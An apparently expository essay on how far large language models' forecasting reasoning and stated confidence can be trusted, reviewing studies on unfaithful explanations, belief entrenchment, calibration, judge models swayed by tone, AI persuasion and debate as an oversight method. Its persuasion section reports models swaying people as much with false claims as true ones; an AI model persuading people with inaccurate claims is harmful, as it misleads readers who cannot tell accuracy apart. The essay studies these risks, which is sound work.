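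Faithful reasoning would help the reader tell these situations apart. Without it, the only evidence about the fraction is the model's track record. That record can be good even when the stated reasons aren't the real ones, for instance if most of the model's confidence comes from a sound base rate. Human experts have the same problem. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

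A reader who doesn't know what the model's 90% was based on can't update it when the news changes, and has to ask again. Suppose A's own lithography machine passes its tests in 2028, so premise 3 is false. The estimate should now be much lower if it came from the premises, but perhaps should barely move if it came from the base rate.

### Asking whether the conclusion would have changed

The user can test this without waiting until 2028. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which the user changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and asks the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations by a similar standard, whether they predict which edits to the prompt would change the model's behavior. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating program produced the hypothesis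 that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. With the names "a" and "b" instead, the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts, which strongly supports the explanation.

Tools that read a model's internal activity cannot yet replace such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues tried three, and none helped another model predict which edits would matter any better than it could from the transcript alone.

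For the chip argument, the user could open a new conversation, state that A's machine has passed its tests, and ask for the probability again. If A would still fail 40% of the time with one premise false, as assumed earlier, the answer should drop from 90% to about 40%. If it stays near 80%, most of the model's confidence came from something outside the five premises. One reply to each version isn't enough, because the numbers vary between attempts.

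A drop is harder to interpret than no drop. The model might lower its figure because premise 3 mattered, or because it treats the added sentence as a hint about what the user wants to hear. The user can check by adding an equally encouraging sentence unrelated to any of the premises, such as praise for A's chip industry from a well-known professor. If that lowers the figure just as much, the first drop is little evidence that premise 3 mattered.

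## Does longer reasoning make a model more accurate or only more confident?

A model's probability on the chip question can change even when the user adds no new facts, because the model may write pages of reasoning and end up much more confident than it began. The reasoning may have corrected a mistake or worked out something the model had missed at first. But it may only have added reasons for the model's initial answer, in which case the higher probability doesn't mean the answer is more likely to be right.

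### The average change of mind should be zero

Suppose a forecaster thinks country A has a 70% chance of failing, and a test report on A's own lithography machine will come out tomorrow. If she expects to be at 80%, on average, after reading it, she already has reason to say 80% today. A rational reasoner's expected change of mind is therefore zero, whatever the current belief p:

$$E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0$$

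Here $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before the next piece of reasoning or evidence, and $\Delta b$ is the change. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. A rational reasoner's expected change is zero even when one direction is more likely, so the common rule that it can't predict the direction of its next change of mind is only nearly right. Say the forecaster is at 70%, and the report has a 60% chance of being bad for A, which would take her to 90%, and a 40% chance of being good, which would take her to 40%. She is more likely to move up than down, but the average change is zero because 0.6 × 20 equals 0.4 × 30.

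He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to test for *belief entrenchment*, a systematic tendency for reasoning to move a belief further in the direction it already leaned. Their Martingale Score is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the change in belief from the prior belief:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \bar b)}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}$$

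In this formula $b_i$ is the prior belief on question i, and a bar marks an average. Here is an invented example with four questions:

| Belief before reasoning | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The prior beliefs average 0.5 and the changes average zero. The numerator is 0.04 and the denominator is 0.20, so the score is 0.2. On average, a belief that starts 10 percentage points higher moves up by 2 points more. The second belief moved against its initial lean, so a positive score describes the set of questions and doesn't prove a fault in any one answer. A negative score would mean that beliefs tended to move back toward the middle.

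A score of zero is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model would also score zero if it never revised its probabilities or if it raised every one by five percentage points.

### Do models talk themselves further into a belief?

He et al. had six models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, take positions on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. In some runs the models got no special instruction. In others they were told either to be critical of their own opinion or to argue only for what they already believed. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the answer after each step.

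With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, problem and instruction had a positive score. The second column below leaves out the runs in which the model was under orders to be one-sided:

| Problem | Average score | Without the one-sided instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | 0.097 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 |

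The 0.086 for paper review matches the average of the scores' absolute values. With the minus signs included, the average would be 0.057. All three negative scores came from paper review under the one-sided instruction, which is odd because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment.

These scores are for a single step, so even a small one could add up over a long chain of reasoning. If a belief starts at 60% and drifts away from 50% with the same slope at each of ten steps, it ends near 63% with a slope of 0.025 per step and near 75% with a slope of 0.097. The slope may not stay constant over a long chain, however.

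A positive score can also occur when reasoning corrects first estimates that were too close to 50%. Models' forecasts have this flaw, so the forecasting system AIA Forecaster moves its probabilities away from 50%. Suppose a model first estimates 60% and 40% for two events whose true probabilities are 85% and 15%. If reasoning corrects both estimates, they move 25 points in opposite directions, and the Martingale Score is 2.5.

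He and colleagues found evidence against that reading. Forecasting setups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. With chain-of-thought reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, the result of always answering 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. They extended the link to paper review in their main text but withdrew that claim in their limitations section, suggesting that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard of truth. Beliefs still moved slightly toward the truth on average, so reasoning in these experiments seems to have helped a little, though less than it would have without the drift.

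### How much weight can the score bear?

GPT-4o assigned the probabilities in the study. It was told to judge as an independent observer, so the scores reflect how the reasoning moves a reader more than the reasoning model's own confidence. That suits someone who wants to know how reading the chip argument will affect them. Two people who rated a small sample agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72.

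A more serious worry is that GPT-4o received all the steps at once. It was supposed to rate each step using only what came before, but if the ending influenced its early ratings, they would already lean toward the conclusion. The later ratings would then move further in the same direction, and the score would be positive even for a model with no entrenchment.

When a model debated a copy of itself, the effect disappeared in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. On contested opinions, debate reduced the average score from 0.103 to 0.072. But in paper review all 18 scores were positive, averaging 0.14, although a debate turn may be longer than a chain-of-thought step.

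The models are also old, and only one of the six, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model. It showed significantly less entrenchment than the others. He and colleagues say they haven't studied reasoning models systematically, so their result applies least to the models that write the longest chains of reasoning.

### The forecaster that reasoned the most

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses KalshiBench to test five models, including newer reasoning models, on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions settled in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.2, on its highest reasoning setting, used about two million tokens, compared with 224,000 for Claude Opus 4.5. It was less accurate than Claude and had the worst calibration error of the five. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

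The calibration errors are hard to trust, though. The prompt asked each model for a yes or a no and then for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a confidence below 50% only once. It had almost certainly rated its confidence in its own answer, so a confident "no" was counted as a confident "yes". GPT-4.1 may have made the same mistake in the experiment that compared forecasting topics. The mix-up also explains a contradiction between two of Nel's tables. In one, GPT-5.2 is wrong on 28% of its answers above 90% confidence, while in the other its accuracy in that range is 34%. The 34% makes sense only as the share of events that happened.

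Claude followed the instruction far better, with 191 "no" answers and 177 figures below 50, which flatters it in the comparison. A cruder measure, average confidence minus accuracy, avoids most of the problem:

| Model | Published calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
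| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 0.395 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 16.0 points |

All five models are still overconfident, and GPT-5.2 is still near the bottom, but it is no longer an outlier. KalshiBench also never ran GPT-5.2 with less reasoning, so the model's overconfidence could come from some other difference between it and Claude.

### One model, three lengths

Changing the length of reasoning while keeping the model fixed is a much better test. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. On average, more reasoning made the models more accurate and better calibrated.

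The average combines very different results from different question sets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut the calibration error by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, little changed. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts. A model that never learned a date can't work it out by reasoning, as it could the answer to a physics problem. On this set, accuracy rose slightly while the calibration error rose much more.

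Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every length. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. That error rose by 7 points for o3-mini between low and high effort, and by about 2 points for Claude. They take this as a sign that deeper reasoning reinforces mistakes.

A model can become more confident in its wrong answers and still be well calibrated. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 questions right after short reasoning and give every answer 60% confidence, then get 70 right after longer reasoning and give every answer 70%. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but its confidence rises by 10 points on the 30 questions it always gets wrong, because its confidence doesn't distinguish them from the others. Rising confidence on wrong answers is harmful when accuracy doesn't rise with it, as on SimpleQA.

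The same researchers also tried using the extra effort for criticism. They gave a chain of thought to a fresh copy of the model, asked it to find flaws, and had it state a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A neutral prompt that didn't ask for flaws could make overconfidence worse. So it makes sense for a user who wants a second opinion on the chip argument to ask what is wrong with it, though the new confidence figure may be no better than the first.

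### A theory of lock-in and the data behind it

Why might a longer chain produce more confidence than it deserves? Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a mathematical model with these assumptions:

- A model picks a hypothesis at the start and hardly ever abandons it.
- Each new piece of text is at least as likely to support the hypothesis as the piece before, because the supporting text has been piling up.
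- Stated confidence rises with the share of the text that supports the hypothesis.

Suppose a model picks an answer at the start, never changes it, and grows more confident as it writes more. Longer reasoning then makes it more overconfident, because its accuracy depends only on the initial pick. The deduction is valid, but the assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. The assumption that the model keeps its initial answer fails for a model that often writes "wait, that's wrong" and switches to a better one.

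Their data show the first assumption failing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 47 trick questions and asked for four amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 49 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73% | 25 points |
| Step by step | 65% | 34 points |
| Several approaches, with checking | 74% | 25 points |

The model was hugely overconfident throughout, especially when it didn't reason at all. Adding the columns gives an average confidence between 95% and 99% in every condition, so accuracy accounted for nearly all the change. The change from brief to medium reasoning matches the theory's prediction, but it could easily be noise, because there were so few questions and only 574 usable responses out of 1,368 across the whole experiment.

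Hiremath and Hiremath base their conclusion on a different measure, the expected calibration error, which they report as 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 for the four amounts. These numbers can't be right under the paper's own definitions. The expected calibration error averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap, yet 0.015 is far below the overall gap of 0.245.

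They also propose stopping a chain of reasoning when the model's stated confidence exceeds the agreement among several attempts by too much. They haven't tested the rule, and they point out that it fails when every attempt makes the same mistake, because then agreement is high too.

### What does a stated 90% measure?

Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence is closer to a measure of how likely the model is to keep its answer than of how likely the answer is to be right. The discussion above treats stated confidence as an estimate of the latter.

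In the experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and either kept it or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the earlier confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and kept answers from withdrawn ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right (or kept) answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong (or withdrawn) one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 46 tests, confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness, with a score 0.16 higher on average.

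The gap persisted in 15 of the 16 tests of reasoning models. The median gap was 0.16 for reasoning models and 0.13 for the others, but this difference wasn't significant.

Even an honest confidence estimate can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts the truth. If a model keeps every answer above some confidence level, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly but the truth only imperfectly. To account for this, Kumaran compared stated confidence with an internal measure, the probability that the model assigned to the token for its chosen option. In models that answered without reasoning, this probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. After removing what the two measures had in common, the rest of the stated confidence still predicted the decision (0.64) but did not help tell right answers from wrong ones (0.49). Stated confidence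 therefore contains something that isn't evidence about the answer.

Measurements of the internal activity of Gemma 4, one of Google's freely downloadable models, are consistent with this. Activity just after the model answered, before anyone mentioned withdrawing the answer, predicted whether it would later withdraw the answer (a score of 0.94) better than whether the answer was correct (about 0.66). Altering that activity along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

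For reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the final token's probability in four of the seven tests where both were available. This is probably because a long chain of reasoning spreads the model's uncertainty over many tokens, and the probability of the last one captures little of it. Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities anyway. So the user has to work with the "about 90%" stated in the chip argument, though part of that figure may reflect only the model's tendency to defend its conclusion.

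### Reasoning models that know the odds

Some of the best evidence points the other way. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, in which the researchers committed to their analysis before seeing the results. In one test, the model is given a person's sex and current age. It then guesses the age at which the person will die and estimates the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true chance for any guess, so the researchers can score the estimates without waiting for outcomes, and luck doesn't affect the scores.

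| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |

The best possible score was 56.8%, so both the chat models and the reasoning models guessed the ages well, but only the reasoning models' confidence reflected how accurate their guesses were. When a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in the chat models and by less than 2 in the reasoning models.

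The chat group includes some small and old models, such as Claude Haiku 3, which had the worst error at 0.267. But the pattern also holds between models from the same company. DeepSeek-R1 had an error of 0.031 against 0.124 for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3 had 0.029 against 0.085 for GPT-4o. These are still different models rather than one model reasoning at two lengths, so the training may matter more than the amount of text.

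Life expectancy is also unusually well suited to reasoning about confidence, because a model that has learned roughly how death rates rise with age can calculate the probability step by step. There are no comparable statistics for countries trying to make advanced chips.

### New data instead of more thinking

The opposite of entrenchment is overreaction, in which a belief moves too far on each new piece of evidence. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found it in all five frontier models they tested. The models had to find the best candidate in a large set, such as the best variant of a protein, by choosing a batch of experiments, seeing the results and choosing again. To measure beliefs, the researchers had another model read the reasoning at each round and record which options the tested model favored. They also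 inferred beliefs from the experiments the tested model chose, and the two methods broadly agreed.

The models' beliefs moved against their initial lean at every round, as measured by the Martingale Score. The largest shift came after the first results, when the models largely abandoned their earlier beliefs. Replacing the chemical names with neutral labels, or removing the chemistry altogether, did not change the direction of the shifts.

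Akke and colleagues corrected a flaw in the score before drawing this conclusion. If a measured belief is too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have revised its belief. This noise lowers the score and can make a rational reasoner appear to overreact. It can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues reported, which would, if anything, be higher without it.

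Some models make less use of results. Akke and colleagues cite earlier work in which freely available models did no worse at choosing experiments when the outcomes were randomly shuffled, so the models were probably learning little or nothing from the outcomes. They also cite card-drawing experiments in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, and language models also overreacted to weak evidence.

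### Does the kind of task explain the disagreement?

The type of question probably explains a good part of the difference in results. The most convincing comparisons are within a single study, where the models and the measure stay the same. In a study by He and colleagues, drift per step was about four times as large on contested opinions as on forecasts, excluding the one-sided instruction. Mei and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved calibration on science problems and harmed it on obscure facts. Reasoning seems to help when the model can work out the answer, or the odds, from information it already has. It is more likely to add unjustified confidence when the deciding fact is missing or when there is no agreed standard for being right.

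Whether models receive new evidence probably matters too. The entrenched models had only their own text to work from, whereas the overreacting ones received new results every round. Both patterns could occur if models give too much weight to whatever is in front of them, which would be their own earlier reasoning when they receive no new data and the data when they do. Akke and colleagues describe something like this in their experiments, where the models stayed close to candidates they had already seen, but neither study tested the idea in both settings. The studies also differ in the age of their models and in how they measured beliefs.

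The chip question is the kind that should worry a user most, because its deciding facts are missing and few people have a settled view of what makes a good argument about export policy. Without web access, a model that leans toward predicting failure may well become more confident as it writes. With web access, it may change its forecast too much because of one article about a prototype, as another model did with its tariff forecast after reading headlines. A user can't see either change in the final probability, but can get some idea of these changes by asking for a probability before and after the model reasons, on a dozen similar questions, and checking whether the second figures are regularly more extreme.

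### Can training make the stated confidence honest?

A reward that pays one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one ignores confidence completely, so a model loses nothing by always claiming to be certain. The natural remedy is to subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward becomes

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

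For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

$$E[R] = p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

The second term disappears only when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, it scores 0.49 on average by saying 70% and 0.40 by saying 100%. The first term grows with p, so finding better answers still raises the score. A *proper scoring rule* is one that gives the best expected score for stating the honest probability. The rule used to score models' forecasts of the Iran war isn't proper, because it rewards exaggeration.

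This reward also penalizes a model for reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. Reporting 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but earns an average reward of 0.36, while reporting 90% and 30% where they apply earns 0.45.

Preference training damages the calibration of token probabilities, which Mei and colleagues attribute to rewards that aren't proper scoring rules. They call for training that makes reasoning models state lower confidence on problems that are hard for them, and Hiremath and Hiremath call for rewards that penalize confident mistakes. Neither team tested its proposals, so these studies can't show that such training works, even on quiz questions.

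Open-ended questions are also hard to train on because the reward can't be calculated without a known answer, which comes years later for the chip question and never for some others. Training on questions with known answers might teach a model a general caution that carries over to open-ended ones. It might equally teach the model only which kinds of quiz question it tends to get wrong, which wouldn't help a minister with an open-ended question.

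The Martingale Score can be calculated without knowing the outcome, and He and colleagues suggest using it as a training target. They haven't tried this, but they sensibly propose testing whether training on the score also improves the Brier score. One obvious risk is that a model could bring its Martingale Score to zero by choosing a probability in its first sentence and never changing it, however good the later reasons were.

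## Can a reader tell a sound argument from a persuasive one?

A minister deciding on the chip question this year has to act before the outcome is known. She will probably read the model's argument as she would any expert's memo and judge whether it makes sense. That is useful only if forecasts whose reasons look good tend to be more accurate. Researchers can check this using past forecasts where people wrote down their reasons and the outcome is now known.

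### Sixty patterns of reasoning

A forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency launched in 2011 produced hundreds of thousands of written rationales. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 55,463 of them, covering 368 yes-or-no questions. They listed sixty reasoning patterns, which they call *Explanation Quality Markers*, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. One pattern is statistical reasoning, such as working out a base rate from past cases. Another is simplification bias, or treating a complicated situation as simple.

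GPT-4o read each question, forecast and rationale, and marked every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). Karvetski and colleagues then combined the marks into one quality score per rationale. They chose the weights that best predicted accuracy on part of the data and tested them on the rest. For a single forecast, they measured accuracy against the crowd:

$$\text{accuracy} = (p_{\text{crowd}} - y)^2 - (p - y)^2$$

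Here $p$ is the forecast, $p_{\text{crowd}}$ is the median of the 11 forecasts other people made just before it, and $y$ is the outcome, as in the Brier score. A positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd. Comparing forecasters with the crowd keeps them from scoring well just because the questions were easy.

The quality score had a correlation of .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. For forecasters who had written at least ten rationales in a season, the correlation between their average quality and their average accuracy was .51. Older text-analysis methods, which mostly count words of various kinds, managed .06 and .39. These patterns had the largest weights:

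| | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most helpful | The probability matches the reasons; the outcome is called inevitable or impossible | The probability matches the reasons; attention to the time left; agreement with a teammate |
| Most harmful | Extreme confidence; confirmation bias | Simplification bias; a probability that doesn't match the reasons; ignoring past cases |

The table doesn't work as a style guide. Extreme confidence has a negative weight and calling the outcome inevitable or impossible has a positive one, although the two must often occur together. Each weight estimates what a pattern adds once the others are known, so overlapping patterns can have opposite signs. Replacing "will" with "might" wouldn't help either, because speculative words like "could" and "might" also have a negative weight.

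### How little .19 says about one argument

Suppose somebody picks two forecasts at random and bets that the one with the higher quality score is more accurate. If both measures roughly follow bell curves, the chance of winning depends on the correlation r:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of .19, the bet wins about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Squaring the correlation shows that less than 4% of the variation in accuracy is associated with the quality score.

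Much of the rest is luck, because a well-reasoned forecast can still fail. When Karvetski and colleagues compared several ways of predicting a single forecast's accuracy, the quality score did best, with an average correlation of .16, ahead of the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season at .13. The .16 figure is the one that applies to a reader with only one argument. The correlation for forecasters is much higher, at .51, because luck partly cancels out over many forecasts. At that level, the forecaster with the higher quality score is the more accurate of two about 67% of the time.

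The score identified bad reasoning much better than excellent reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the single forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score. The bottom group's Brier scores were worse than the crowd's by 0.13 on average, about the difference between giving an event that happens a 59% chance and giving it an 80% chance. In the third group from the bottom, the deficit was only 0.04. Accuracy rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

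The chip argument's obvious faults are therefore a fair reason to discount its 90%, though their absence would have been little reason to accept it. The argument uses "will" and "will not" for uncertain events, and it leaves out how often countries in A's position have caught up.

### Readers reward length

In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated how useful some of the rationales were. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the quality score on 5,190 rationales. The ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at only .07, compared with .23 for the score. Raters agreed with each other only modestly, with an average correlation of .33.

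The raters favored many of the right things, such as concrete facts, but gave them the wrong weights. Ratings correlated at .62 with the square root of a rationale's length, although length had almost no correlation with accuracy (−.03). Extreme confidence was the pattern most strongly associated with inaccuracy in this sample, but it hardly affected the ratings.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters, who were given the reasons without the probability, while GPT-4o was given both. The most helpful pattern was whether the two matched, which the raters couldn't check, so some of GPT-4o's advantage may come from having more information.

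People also did slightly better in a newer study, in which participants rated the helpfulness of 42,809 rationales. The average rating had a correlation of .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with .16 for the quality score. The questions were settled in the summer of 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended, so that data can't have included the outcomes. But length was again the best predictor of the ratings, with a correlation of .53. Each rating in these comparisons is an average over at least three people, so a minister reading alone would probably do worse.

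### Do the patterns work on a model's argument?

People wrote all of these rationales, usually in a few dozen words. Someone who writes a hasty, crude explanation has probably put little work into the forecast. A model writes fluent paragraphs whether or not it has accurate information about the subject, so the same patterns could be much less informative in its rationales. Karvetski and colleagues don't report a test on model-written rationales.

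A model can also add the helpful patterns on request. The user could ask for the chip argument again with a base rate, a remark about the time left and less sweeping language. The new version would look more like a good forecaster's work, but it would contain no new information about A's machines. According to *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), telling models to start from a base rate didn't significantly improve their forecasts. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning, which updates a probability by formal rules as evidence comes in, made the forecasts significantly worse.

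*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared the rationales that a panel of people and two panels of models gave for their risk estimates. A model checked each rationale for 11 reasoning patterns. The patterns accounted for only about 2% of the variation beyond what the panel and the task explained. The GPT panel's rationales were three times as long as the human ones and used every pattern more often. Such rationales would presumably have impressed the tournament's raters, but the comparison doesn't show whether the estimates were better.

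The work on AIA Forecaster comes closest to a direct test. A model read ten arguments and tried to pick the best forecast, but it gained almost nothing by choosing. But all ten arguments came from the same system working on the same question, so they probably differed less in quality than arguments by ten different people would.

### Models as judges of reasoning

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's reasoning. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, did this for forecasts on Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction-market questions. A judge model gave each forecast a mark from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

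| Model | Choice of sources | Use of evidence | Combining the evidence | Fit between reasons and forecast | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.74 |
| Grok 4 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 2.88 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.87 |

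The models differed most in how well they combined the evidence. Yang and colleagues think this is why GPT-5 forecast better than the others. They suggest that models which can already find and extract evidence gain more from better reasoning than from more information. That is plausible, but we can't tell from five averages whether a model's well-argued forecasts come true more often than its badly argued ones. The minister would need that comparison because she has one argument from one model.

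People graded 170 of the forecasts by the same rules, and their marks differed from the judge's by less than half a point on average. This doesn't show that they agreed on which arguments were better, because if most marks lie between 3 and 4, two judges can be half a point apart and still rank the arguments differently. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result. The AI judge's marks were typically within 0.75 points of people's on a ten-point scale, but the correlation between them over 60 examples was only .34.

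A judge can also approve of the reasoning behind a wrong answer. In *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated how well a model's reasoning supported its answers to questions about time series (measurements taken at successive moments). Reasoning behind right answers averaged 4.90 out of 5, and reasoning behind wrong ones averaged 4.43. Both scores fit the judge's task, since a false conclusion can follow from a false premise. But a reader who checks only whether the reasons support the conclusion will approve of many wrong answers.

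### Judges that make excuses

A judge model usually explains its verdict, and the explanation may be a rationalization. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models which of two summaries of a document was better. In most of their experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better. The judges almost never declared a tie when they were simply told to pick the better summary and explain why.

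Tapwal and colleagues then padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing the facts. They compared three ways of judging:

| Method | Verdicts that moved toward the padded summary | Verdicts that moved toward the assertive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a short explanation | 4–11% | 4–11% |
| Reasoning through set criteria first | 9–14% | 8–14% |
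| Evidence first, then scores, then a verdict | 0–2% | 0–2% |

With the first method, roughly half of the explanations echoed the change in tone, even though it added no facts. The judges were easier to sway when they reasoned through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, so their longer, more structured explanations came with less reliable verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns extra marks on criteria such as fluency.

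Under the third method, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts. It can't change the notes afterward and must base its scores on them alone. The judge also called a tie on 82% to 94% of the equal pairs under this method, which left fewer verdicts to sway. But it called ties on 71% to 84% under the second method, which was still the worst of the three, so ties can't explain the whole improvement.

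These results come from tests of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on summaries only, and they lack confidence intervals. Larger judge models may be harder to sway, though other model judges have also favored longer reports that were no better argued.

### What makes people believe an argument

Experiments have found a similar bias toward length in people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the explanations accompanying models' answers and measured people's confidence in those answers. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are now very old models, but the finding concerns how readers respond to explanations.

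Readers did respond sensibly to hedges. "I am not sure" in an explanation lowered their confidence more than "I am somewhat sure" did. Hedges would be useful if models used them when they were likely to be wrong. A cautious tone alone isn't enough reason to trust an answer, because deep-research agents often write one-sided answers in careful language.

Conversation gives a model more chances to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. This is how far opinions moved compared with a chat about something non-political:

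| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

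The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI used fewer intensifying words than people did, so emphatic language doesn't explain its advantage.

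In these conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Participants could hardly tell how accurate a persuader was. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only .05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were just as strongly associated with a sense of having learned a lot.

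The researchers had instructed these models to persuade people about policy, so an ordinary answer to the chip question may have a weaker effect. The effect also fades, though too slowly to help a minister who decides the same afternoon. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Can two models argue their way to the truth?

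Models' persuasive skill might help readers if they heard arguments for both sides. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or another model decides which answer is right. The hope is that a false argument is easier to attack than to defend.

An opponent can help a reader judge arguments if he is better at talking her out of unsound ones than sound ones. Suppose she accepts 80% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones. If half of all arguments are sound, an argument she accepts has a 53% chance of being sound. Now suppose the opponent talks her out of 60% of the unsound arguments she would have accepted, but only 20% of the sound ones. She then accepts 64% of the sound arguments and 28% of the unsound ones, so an accepted argument has a 70% chance of being sound. If the opponent were equally effective against both kinds, the reader would accept fewer arguments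 but the chance would stay at 53%.

Whether a reader can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one therefore depends on whether unsound arguments are easier to attack. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some evidence that they are. Models argued subjective questions before a judge, either alone or against an opponent, and were more persuasive when they defended the side they already favored, as measured beforehand. The paper presents this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but leaves open whether that will hold for highly capable AI.

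Subjective questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show that judges ended up closer to the truth. A model can also argue honestly and still be wrong. If both debaters learned the same false claim about A's prototype from their training data, neither will challenge it.

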